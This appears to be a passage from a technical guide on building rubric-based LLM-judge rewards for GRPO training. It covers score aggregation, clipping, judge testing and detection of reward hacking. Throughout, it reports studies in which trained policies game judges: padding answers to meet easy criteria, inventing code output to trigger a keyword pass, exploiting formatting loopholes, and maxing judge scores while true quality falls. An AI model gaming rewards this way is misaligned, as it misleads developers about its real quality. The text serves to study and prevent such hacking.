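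$Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between a score and the judge's average for responses with the same status on that criterion.

In the example, the average gain is 4 and the better response meets one more criterion than the other. Without the division by $K$, the base signal is +4 and the imbalance term is (2 − 4) + (2 − 4) − (8 − 4) = −8. The total is −4, so the worse response scores higher. If the better response had been the one to meet the high-gain criterion, the imbalance term would have widened its lead.

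Fan and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B as judge, on labelled responses from the dataset Xie and colleagues used in their work on small judges. The gains averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. The summed log-odds ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

### Making the gains equal can lower accuracy

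When Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by rescaling each criterion so that every gain equals 1, the share of groups with all their responses in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. It fell even though they rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have during training.

They attribute the fall partly to the residuals. Suppose the judge's scores vary randomly by about 1 point on every criterion. Dividing by a gain of 8 reduces that noise to 0.125, but dividing by a gain of 2 only reduces it to 0.5. The rescaled sum therefore gives more weight to noise on the criteria that the judge separates least clearly. A small gain can be a useful sign that the judge's scores are uncertain.

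But the experiment may exaggerate the harm. When all or none of the responses in a group met a criterion, the researchers could not calculate a gain, so they left those scores on their original scale. Random variation of a few points in those scores could outweigh the rescaled scores, which differ by about 1. When they rescaled probabilities, which already lie between 0 and 1, accuracy fell less, from 74.58% to 71.70%. The drop was also smaller for probabilities than for log-odds in every other combination of judge and dataset they tested.

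Adding up yes/no verdicts avoids extreme scores but produces many ties. The table shows the share of groups in which each formula put every response in the right order. RubricHub-6 is a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, and its labels come from a model instead of people.

| Scores in the sum | Mistral-7B, Xie's data | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, Xie's data | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
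|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdicts | 31.41% | 2.30% | 62.83% | 17.17% |
| Probabilities of "yes" | 74.58% | 13.45% | 85.13% | 36.11% |
| Log-odds | 75.30% | 14.87% | 84.89% | 36.99% |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.22% | 16.11% | 85.37% | 42.12% |

The measure is strict because one tie between unequal responses makes the whole group wrong. A looser measure is how often the judge puts a best response first, with partial credit for ties. On Xie's data, the larger judge scored 95.04% on this measure with yes/no verdicts and 96.16% with log-odds. In GRPO, ties reduce how much the policy learns from each group, though most of what it learns is still right.

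The dataset's importance weights did not reliably improve accuracy. They count hard requirements three times as much as soft ones, and the correct ranking in this test used the same weights. Applying them in the sum still lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. A small network that learned weights from labelled examples raised accuracy in nine of the ten.

### Clipping extreme scores

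Fan and colleagues propose limiting how much any one criterion can contribute. For each group of responses, their method works as follows:

1. Collect the log-odds for every response on every criterion and sort them.
2. Try each way of splitting the sorted list into a low part and a high part, and find the median of each part.
3. Keep the split for which the scores lie closest to their own part's median, in total.
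4. Raise any score below the lower median to that median, and lower any score above the upper median to that one.
5. Average the clipped scores for each response.

If the earlier example with gains of 8, 2 and 2 includes a third response that also meets the second and third criteria, the nine scores are four 0s, four 2s and one 8. The best split puts the 0s in the low part and the other scores in the high part, so the medians are 0 and 2. Clipping lowers the 8 to 2. The response that meets one criterion then totals 2 and the other two total 4 each, which is the right order.

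The method depends on the other scores in the group. With only the original two responses, the limits would be 0 and 8, and the mistake would remain. Larger groups make it easier to tell that a score is unusual.

Clipping improved the ranking only modestly in most settings, and on a separate test set it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's figure from 81.57% to 81.00%. Most of the effect came from the upper limit. Clipping at that limit alone ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for both limits.

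The effect on training was much larger. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to write, using prompts with 31 or 32 criteria and Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. They did three training runs with each formula and tested the resulting policies on WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100.

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43.32 |
| Log-odds | 45.83 |
| Probabilities | 48.53 |
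| Clipped log-odds | 52.24 |

The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.42, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

Log-odds and probabilities ranked responses about equally well with this judge, but the policies trained on them ended up nearly three points apart. One likely reason is that GRPO uses the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If four responses get rewards of 20, 5, 4 and 3, with the 20 caused by one extreme criterion score, their advantages are +1.72, −0.43, −0.57 and −0.72, so training discourages the second-best response. If clipping lowers the 20 to 6, the order stays the same but the advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training encourages the second-best response.

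Log-odds suit a single yes/no question, but these results suggest clipping them before adding up scores across many criteria. Clipping needs no labels or extra judge calls and takes almost no computing time.

### Normalising each criterion within the group

A different approach stretches each criterion's scores separately, so that even a small difference within the group affects the reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, where they train a model to answer questions about images. For the many criteria that have a known answer, a judge only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one.

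The program's scores often bunch together. When it measures how closely a transcription matches the correct text, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. The researchers therefore rescale each criterion using the lowest and highest scores in the group and a pass mark:

- If some responses pass and others fail, the scores run from 0 to 1.
- If all of them pass, the scores run from 0.5 to 1.
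- If all of them fail, the scores run from 0 to 0.5.

With a pass mark of 0.5, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the highest of three failing scores doesn't become 1.

Fan and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about stretching a judge's own scores. The difference between 0.99 and 0.91 is real if a program counted the mistakes, but it may be noise if the numbers are a judge's probabilities. Stretching would turn that noise into half of the full scale. Clipping doesn't enlarge small differences, because it applies the same limits to every criterion and leaves scores within those limits unchanged.

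Yu and colleagues' policies averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 image benchmarks than policies trained with a reward that checked only the final answer. Those gains come from the whole method, including separate criteria for intermediate steps, so they don't show how much the normalisation contributed.

### Letting the judge do the weighting

Instead of choosing a formula, the developer can give the judge all the criteria and ask for one overall score (implicit aggregation). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early study from Scale AI, compared this with a weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each prompt had its own rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria.

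For the sum, the judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake. For the overall score, the judge was given the criteria with their importance labels and returned a number from 1 to 10 without writing any reasoning first.

Both versions improved the policy, and the overall score gave the strongest results. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret but may be brittle and hard to tune. The weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. In another experiment, removing the importance labels raised the policy's score on medical conversations from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

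The rubric seemed to help the smallest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy trained on overall scores reached 26.7% when the judge saw the rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 25.0% and 24.9%. These uneven results suggest that chance played a part, but the rubric never made the policy worse.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies, mostly by checking how many points from a medical rubric their answers covered. A policy could do well on that measure by writing long, badly organised answers that covered more points.

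### When the sum trains a worse policy

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the coverage and appropriateness of answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is how many of the points specific to a conversation the answer includes. Appropriateness is how well the answer meets more general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. The researchers kept these general criteria out of training.

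Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO, using rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. When the reward was a sum, the judge returned a yes/no verdict on every criterion in one reply, with no explanation. The table gives averages over three training runs, graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
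| Weighted sum of verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Groups of criteria, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Groups of criteria, rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Summing the criterion scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. An overall score did better on both measures. The pattern was similar for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 29.5 for appropriateness when trained with the sum and 47.6 when trained with the overall score.

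One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. The policy trained on rewritten groups met both criteria in about 5,300 characters.

With all these rewards, the policy scored lower for appropriateness after training than before. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring example answers did better, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness with coverage about as high as the best policy in the table. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, but the result shows that the rubrics weren't the problem. This simpler method is also worth testing for a developer who has good example answers.

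#### How easy criteria replace important ones

When criterion scores are summed, each criterion contributes a fixed share of the reward. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, a response that fails to send someone to hospital loses one-thirtieth of the reward, about 3.3 points out of 100. Reminding them to rest and drink water might meet two other criteria and add 6.7 points. The policy may not yet be able to recognise the emergency, but it can easily add two reminders, so training pushes it towards the reminders.

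Before training the model, the researchers checked this by editing its answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
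| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so omitting the key advice had no clear effect on any of the rewards. But merely mentioning an item raised the sum by 7.3 points. By these figures, an answer that dropped the key advice and named one more item would gain about six points.

The overall score rewarded a bare mention much less and penalised the unnecessary test, although no criterion prohibited it. A more detailed reward can therefore train a worse policy, because each extra criterion gives the policy another way to earn points, and the sum of the criterion scores doesn't reflect the harm that earning those points does to the answer as a whole.

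#### Explanations that the researchers tested

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but didn't improve appropriateness, which stayed at 27.1. Adjusting the weights didn't help either. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, ignoring duplicates and formatting, and subtracting points for unnecessary tests gave an appropriateness score of 25.3.

A strong enough penalty for drifting from the starting policy raised appropriateness to 49.3, but it kept coverage low, at 28.4, because the policy had barely changed.

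The measured loss in appropriateness depends on the grader. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge. A grader from OpenAI generally gave lower scores, but it also rated the policy trained on summed criterion scores below the one trained on overall scores, and both below the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians almost as often as they agree with one another, so its scores are reasonably credible.

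#### Where the problem is smaller

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers science, general dialogue and writing. It measures appropriateness with four general criteria, such as whether the answer avoids repetition. Training on the sum lowered the appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

In science, many criteria require a derivation or a calculation, so an answer gets no credit for merely naming something. The researchers think the policy lost points there by adding correct but unrequested material. Switching to an overall score recovered only 0.5 to 3.2 points. It is also debatable whether the science policy got worse. When the two models compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro strongly preferred the trained policy, while OpenAI's model strongly preferred the untrained one.

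Fan and colleagues trained their policies only on writing, where summing criterion scores is relatively safe, so their results are limited evidence for clipping in other domains. Clipping stops one extreme score from dominating, but it doesn't stop the policy from neglecting a hard criterion and making up the score on two easy ones. It might even encourage this if the gain on the hard criterion were large enough to be clipped.

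### Limiting what easy criteria can earn

The grouped rewards in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keep some of the detail of a checklist while making this exchange harder. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In an emergency, the stages might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

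Let $p_j$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $j$, and suppose these probabilities are independent. In a sum, becoming more likely to meet criterion $i$ always pays in proportion to that criterion's weight. In a group $I$, it pays in proportion to

$$W_I \prod_{j \in I,\, j \ne i} p_j,$$

where $W_I$ is the group's total weight. Take a group of three criteria, each with a weight of 1. If the policy meets each of the other two only 10% of the time, improving on the third is worth 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03, compared with 1 in a sum. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, the improvement is worth about 2.7. The policy therefore gains most by completing a stage that it has nearly mastered.

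In the rewritten version, each group of criteria also has a failure clause, which describes a mistake that loses all of the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. Partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3) as all-or-nothing credit, so the strict rule may not be necessary. Putting all the criteria in one group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. It also gave identical rewards to every response in about two-thirds of the sampled response groups, which gives GRPO no training signal from those groups.

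In these experiments, the judge gave one verdict on each group of criteria as a whole. If a developer instead asks a small judge about each criterion separately and requires every answer to be "yes", the judge's errors compound. For example, if the judge recognises 90% of the cases in which a response meets a criterion, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all five criteria in a group will pass only 59% of the time.

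Another option is to make the sum conditional on the essential criteria. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on at least two. This prevents optional points from offsetting a serious failure. But they apply the rule after rescaling the scores within the group, which can be harsh. If three responses score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 on each of two essential criteria, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The second and third responses get no reward, although both were nearly perfect. Applying the rule to the original scores would avoid this.

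The simplest change is to add one criterion to every rubric, asking whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. In the medical runs, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum, without reducing coverage, and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall score. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so the test somewhat overstates its benefit. The judge also applied it unreliably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the judge had failed on this criterion, and disagreed with 52% of the judge's decisions.

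## Testing the judge before training starts

With a few hundred labelled responses, a developer can learn most of what can be known about a judge before training. Overall accuracy matters less than whether the judge's errors are random or follow a pattern, and whether its scores separate the responses written by the policy being trained.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose a judge gives 1 point to the response it prefers in a pair and 0 to the other, and picks the wrong one at random 25% of the time. The better response gets 0.75 points on average and the worse one 0.25. The expected difference is half that of a perfect judge, but it still favours the better response, so more samples can make up for the errors. The majority of nine independent verdicts on the same pair would be right 95% of the time. In training, evidence for a useful behaviour builds up in a similar way over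 thousands of different pairs.

Suppose another judge always picks the longer response, which is better in 75% of pairs. This judge is also 75% accurate, but more samples don't help, because they all share the same bias towards length. The policy learns to write longer responses, and length soon stops predicting quality.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

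$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Only the noise averages out, so the policy can raise its reward by increasing $B$ instead of quality.

### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a judge that passes or fails each response. The key quantity is

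$$J = \text{share of good responses passed} - \text{share of bad responses passed}.$$

$J$ is the fraction of good responses a judge passes minus the fraction of bad ones it passes. A judge that passes 90% of good responses and 40% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.5, as does one that wrongly rejects 25% of good responses and wrongly passes 25% of bad ones. The average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if $J$ is negative, the policy gets worse.

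The result assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is good, that the policy already writes some good responses, and that training can continue indefinitely with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Real runs have limited budgets. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the programming scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments. With $J$ at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

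Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed some of the test results used as the reward. The policy scored 0.487 before training and 0.900 after training on correct results. Reversing all the results for a group of responses 10% of the time lowered the final score only slightly, to 0.891, while reversing results for individual responses at the same rate lowered it to 0.864. A judge's random errors usually affect individual responses, so 0.864 is the more relevant figure.

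A further experiment replaced the tests with language-model judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but when the smaller one predicted a pass, it was wrong more often. Each figure comes from one run, and the test set had only 90 problems.

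*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and also found that accepting incorrect answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. The policy's average score was 48.4 without noise, 47.8 when 10% of correct answers were marked incorrect, and 46.8 when 10% of incorrect answers were marked correct.

Some models tolerate more reward noise in training than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so results showing tolerance to noise may not apply to other models.

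### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a program that checked the answers, and made the program err either randomly or consistently. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In one test of consistent errors, the program passed any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy after training was 85.6% without errors, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

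The difference came from the behaviour that came with each word. A policy that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but training rewarded a policy that used "python" for writing code and inventing the code's output instead of calculating.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect judge would give to responses with a given feature. Features that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common features with a positive conditional advantage usually stopped progress early, and rare features with a negative one tended to disappear.

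The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to a worse policy. Consistently rejecting good answers did less harm. When the program rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

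A policy also has to produce a feature before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted any answer without the required box around it. A policy seeded with the habit of omitting the box began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. A policy without this seeding omitted the box in only 5 of 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw.

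### Ties and near-ties under GRPO

In GRPO, a group of responses with identical scores provides no learning signal, which is right only if the responses are equally good. In other groups, GRPO enlarges small differences in score.

When scores are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, scores of 7.31, 7.30, 7.30 and 7.30 give the first response an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, the same as scores of 9, 3, 3 and 3 would.

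Expected scores capture small differences that whole-number scores miss, but they almost never tie, so even a group of equally good responses produces a full-sized update. Whole-number scores avoid this only if the software takes the most likely score instead of drawing one at random. Suppose the judge gives each of four equally good responses a 7 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. The most likely score is 7 for all four, but randomly drawn scores would all match only about 25% of the time, so the other 75% of such groups would train the policy on noise.

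The damage from a judge's noise depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between responses. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the judge's errors as independent and normally distributed. Under that assumption, if a response's true quality is one standard deviation above the mean of its group of eight, its advantage has the right sign 98% of the time when the noise is half as large as the true spread, 86% when they are equal and 64% when the noise is three times as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of noise, halving the spread of the rewards quadruples the minimum variance of GRPO's updates.

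The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, while another variant, DAPO, changes which groups contribute (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), where the rewards were noisy and close together.

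Dividing within each group isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with rewards based on how many people had named each item. The division could give an item named by one person out of 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run became unstable after about 850 steps, but another model trained well with the same kind of reward and a control on length.

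With expected scores, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a cautious choice, as is skipping groups whose spread is no larger than the judge's noise. Either one keeps small score differences from influencing training as much as large ones.

### Why a more accurate reward can train a worse policy

Accuracy measures only whether the reward ranks responses correctly, not how far apart their scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy trains slowly when its likely responses get nearly equal rewards, however accurate the reward is. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

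The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. Several other reward models were trained to imitate it, and another reward kept the true scores in the same order but with smaller gaps between them. The table shows some of these rewards, adjusted to a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
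|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imitation worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the policy's improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations cover only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance. In longer runs, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and sometimes made the policy worse.

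The main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would cancel a uniform reduction in the gaps between scores, so low variance should slow training less under GRPO. The main danger of low variance under GRPO is that noise makes up more of the difference between scores.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason why a judge's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one. Training on these rewards first makes the mediocre response dominant, then stalls. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score can speed up progress towards the best one. The proof uses a simplified policy and a single prompt.

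They also trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when it ignored errors in which the wrongly preferred response still scored below the policy's average, but the correlations remained weak.

The same pattern appears with language-model judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but the policies trained on them were better in seven of eight comparisons, often by small margins. This is probably because the ratings produced fewer ties.

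Accuracy still matters, particularly when the judge only decides whether a task succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a phone-operating agent with four rewards. The agent's success rate was 54.6% with a rule-based checker that was 94.6% accurate, 45.4% with a judge that was 92.2% accurate, and 42.6% and 39.9% with two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. Of those two, the judge that wrongly passed fewer attempts did slightly better, but they tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. *R-Align* (2026) also found that judges with similar benchmark scores can produce opposite training results.

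### A test procedure

1. **Collect groups of responses from the policy.** Use prompts from the planned run, the same sampling settings and the same number of responses per prompt. Razin and colleagues' table shows why other models' responses are a poor substitute: the reward that was most accurate on those among their imitations was the least accurate on the policy's own.

2. **Label a sample.** Have people or a stronger judge rank each group without seeing the scores, and let them mark responses as equal. If a stronger judge does most of the labelling, have people check some of it. In *EvoRS* (2026), three strong models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs, but their combined ranking had an agreement of only 0.71 with people on a 20-group check.

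3. **Measure ranking accuracy within groups.** Four responses give six pairs. Count how often the judge gives the better response the higher score, with half a point for a tie. Don't compare responses to different prompts, because GRPO never does.

4. **Count ties.** Record the share of tied pairs and the share of groups with identical scores. If ties are common, use expected scores or have the judge rank the group. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge's separate scores tied in half of the pairs, while its rankings tied in 2.7%.

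5. **Compare the spread with the noise.** *Thomson* (2026) estimates noise by having the judge score the same response repeatedly. This works for sampled scores, but an expected score barely changes between calls, so its noise has to come from the next test.

6. **Reword the judge's prompt.** Try at least three versions with the same meaning and check whether the order within each group changes. A shift that affects the whole group equally is harmless. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), rewording alone changed one judge's measured win rate from 67.3% to 75.0%.

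7. **Test for preferences about length, order and style.** Compare accuracy on pairs where the better response is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. For a pairwise judge, swap the order of the responses. For style, add headings, padding or a more confident tone without changing the content, and see whether the score rises. One untrained judge described earlier often gave top marks to fluent but worthless critiques. Empty responses are worth including too, since Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a single colon.

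If the judge favours a feature, developers should check how often the policy already produces it and whether responses with that feature are better or worse than average. The most dangerous features are those that are already common and tend to appear in bad responses.

No single accuracy score guarantees a useful reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But Lee and colleagues trained a good summarisation policy with a judge that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs.

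### An example from labels to decision

Suppose a developer collects four responses to each of 100 prompts, which gives 600 pairs. People see a clear difference in 500 of them. The judge's expected scores put 375 of those 500 in the right order, an accuracy of 75%.

The developer then splits the pairs by length and finds that the judge is far less accurate when the better response is shorter. The developer adds an instruction to ignore length and penalise padding, then repeats the test on 100 new groups with the same mix of pairs.

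| Pairs | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer (300) | 270 right (90%) | 246 right (82%) |
| Better response is shorter (200) | 105 right (53%) | 154 right (77%) |
| All (500) | 375 right (75%) | 400 right (80%) |

The original judge isn't ready to be used in training, because its accuracy is close to chance when quality and length conflict. The revised judge gets more of the longer responses wrong, but its errors are much less consistent. The remaining five-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

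Next, the developer rewords the revised prompt three ways. With each group's mean subtracted, a response's score typically varies by 0.2 points between wordings. The standard deviation of scores within a group is usually about 0.6, but in 12 groups it is below 0.2. The developer sets the training software to skip any group below that threshold and starts a short trial run.

If the remaining errors look random, the labels can also help correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often a reward passes bad responses and fails good ones, then adjusts training. In one programming test, this raised one small policy's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%. The method assumes one error rate for all good responses and another for all bad ones, so it wouldn't remove a preference for longer responses.

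### What passing the tests cannot show

The tests cover only the kinds of responses the policy writes before training. Even if the judge rejects all 300 bad responses in a sample, it could still pass up to about 1% of bad responses overall. In a run with two million responses, it could reward thousands of bad ones, and training makes the kinds it rewards more common.

Answers from a better policy can also be harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one judge's acceptance rate on a fixed set of problems rose from 57% to 91% during training, but the policy's accuracy, measured on its most likely answers, did not detectably improve.

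The tests also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge shares with whoever labelled the sample. If both give confident answers too much credit, the judge will look accurate despite this error. Having people label some of the sample reduces this risk, but people also have preferences about length and style.

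## Training the policy and detecting reward hacking

A judge that does well in tests before training can still produce a bad policy. In a controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, every policy trained on a judge that scored without reasoning ended up severely hacking the reward, even when the judge had agreed closely with a much stronger model. Developers therefore need to check the policy during training with something other than the judge that supplies the reward.

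### How Liu and colleagues compared the judges

The comparison comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the study cited for hardware costs in the budgeting section. Its reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it scores. The judge rated responses from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely they followed the user's instruction.

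The researchers used about 164,000 examples with these ratings to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the reference judge. The reasoning-free judges learned only its scores. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to reproduce its written reasoning, a method called distillation. They then had a round of GRPO with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

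where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the reference judge's. An invalid score earned −1. This last round mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%.

The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, all of which could already follow instructions. The researchers trained them with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 other instructions, using the training judge's expected score as the reward. During training, this judge and a reference judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. If the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's falls, the policy is exploiting the training judge.

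### Reasoning-free judges failed at every size

Reward hacking occurred with every reasoning-free judge. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They first added a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, but the Llama policy still hacked the reward at all four strengths they tested, which spanned a hundredfold range. They also had the reference judge write a rubric for each instruction, which the small judge received both during its own training and when it served as the reward. The rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from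 87.8 to 89.7 after it, but the policies still hacked the reward.

### Distilled reasoning judges, and why agreement was a poor guide

Policies trained on the distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept scoring higher with the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge was too small to sustain such gains. Policies trained on it peaked higher than those trained on its reasoning-free counterpart and then declined less severely.

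The reasoning judges needed distillation from the reference judge's reasoning to reduce reward hacking. When the researchers trained them with GRPO alone, the policies hacked the reward much as they had with reasoning-free judges. A Qwen3 4B that reasoned but had not been fine-tuned as a judge brought only limited improvement.

The table lists the judges by their agreement with the reference judge, out of 100.

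| Judge | Agreement | Result under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, reasoning-free, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Kept gaining |
| 14B, reasoning-free | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Kept gaining |
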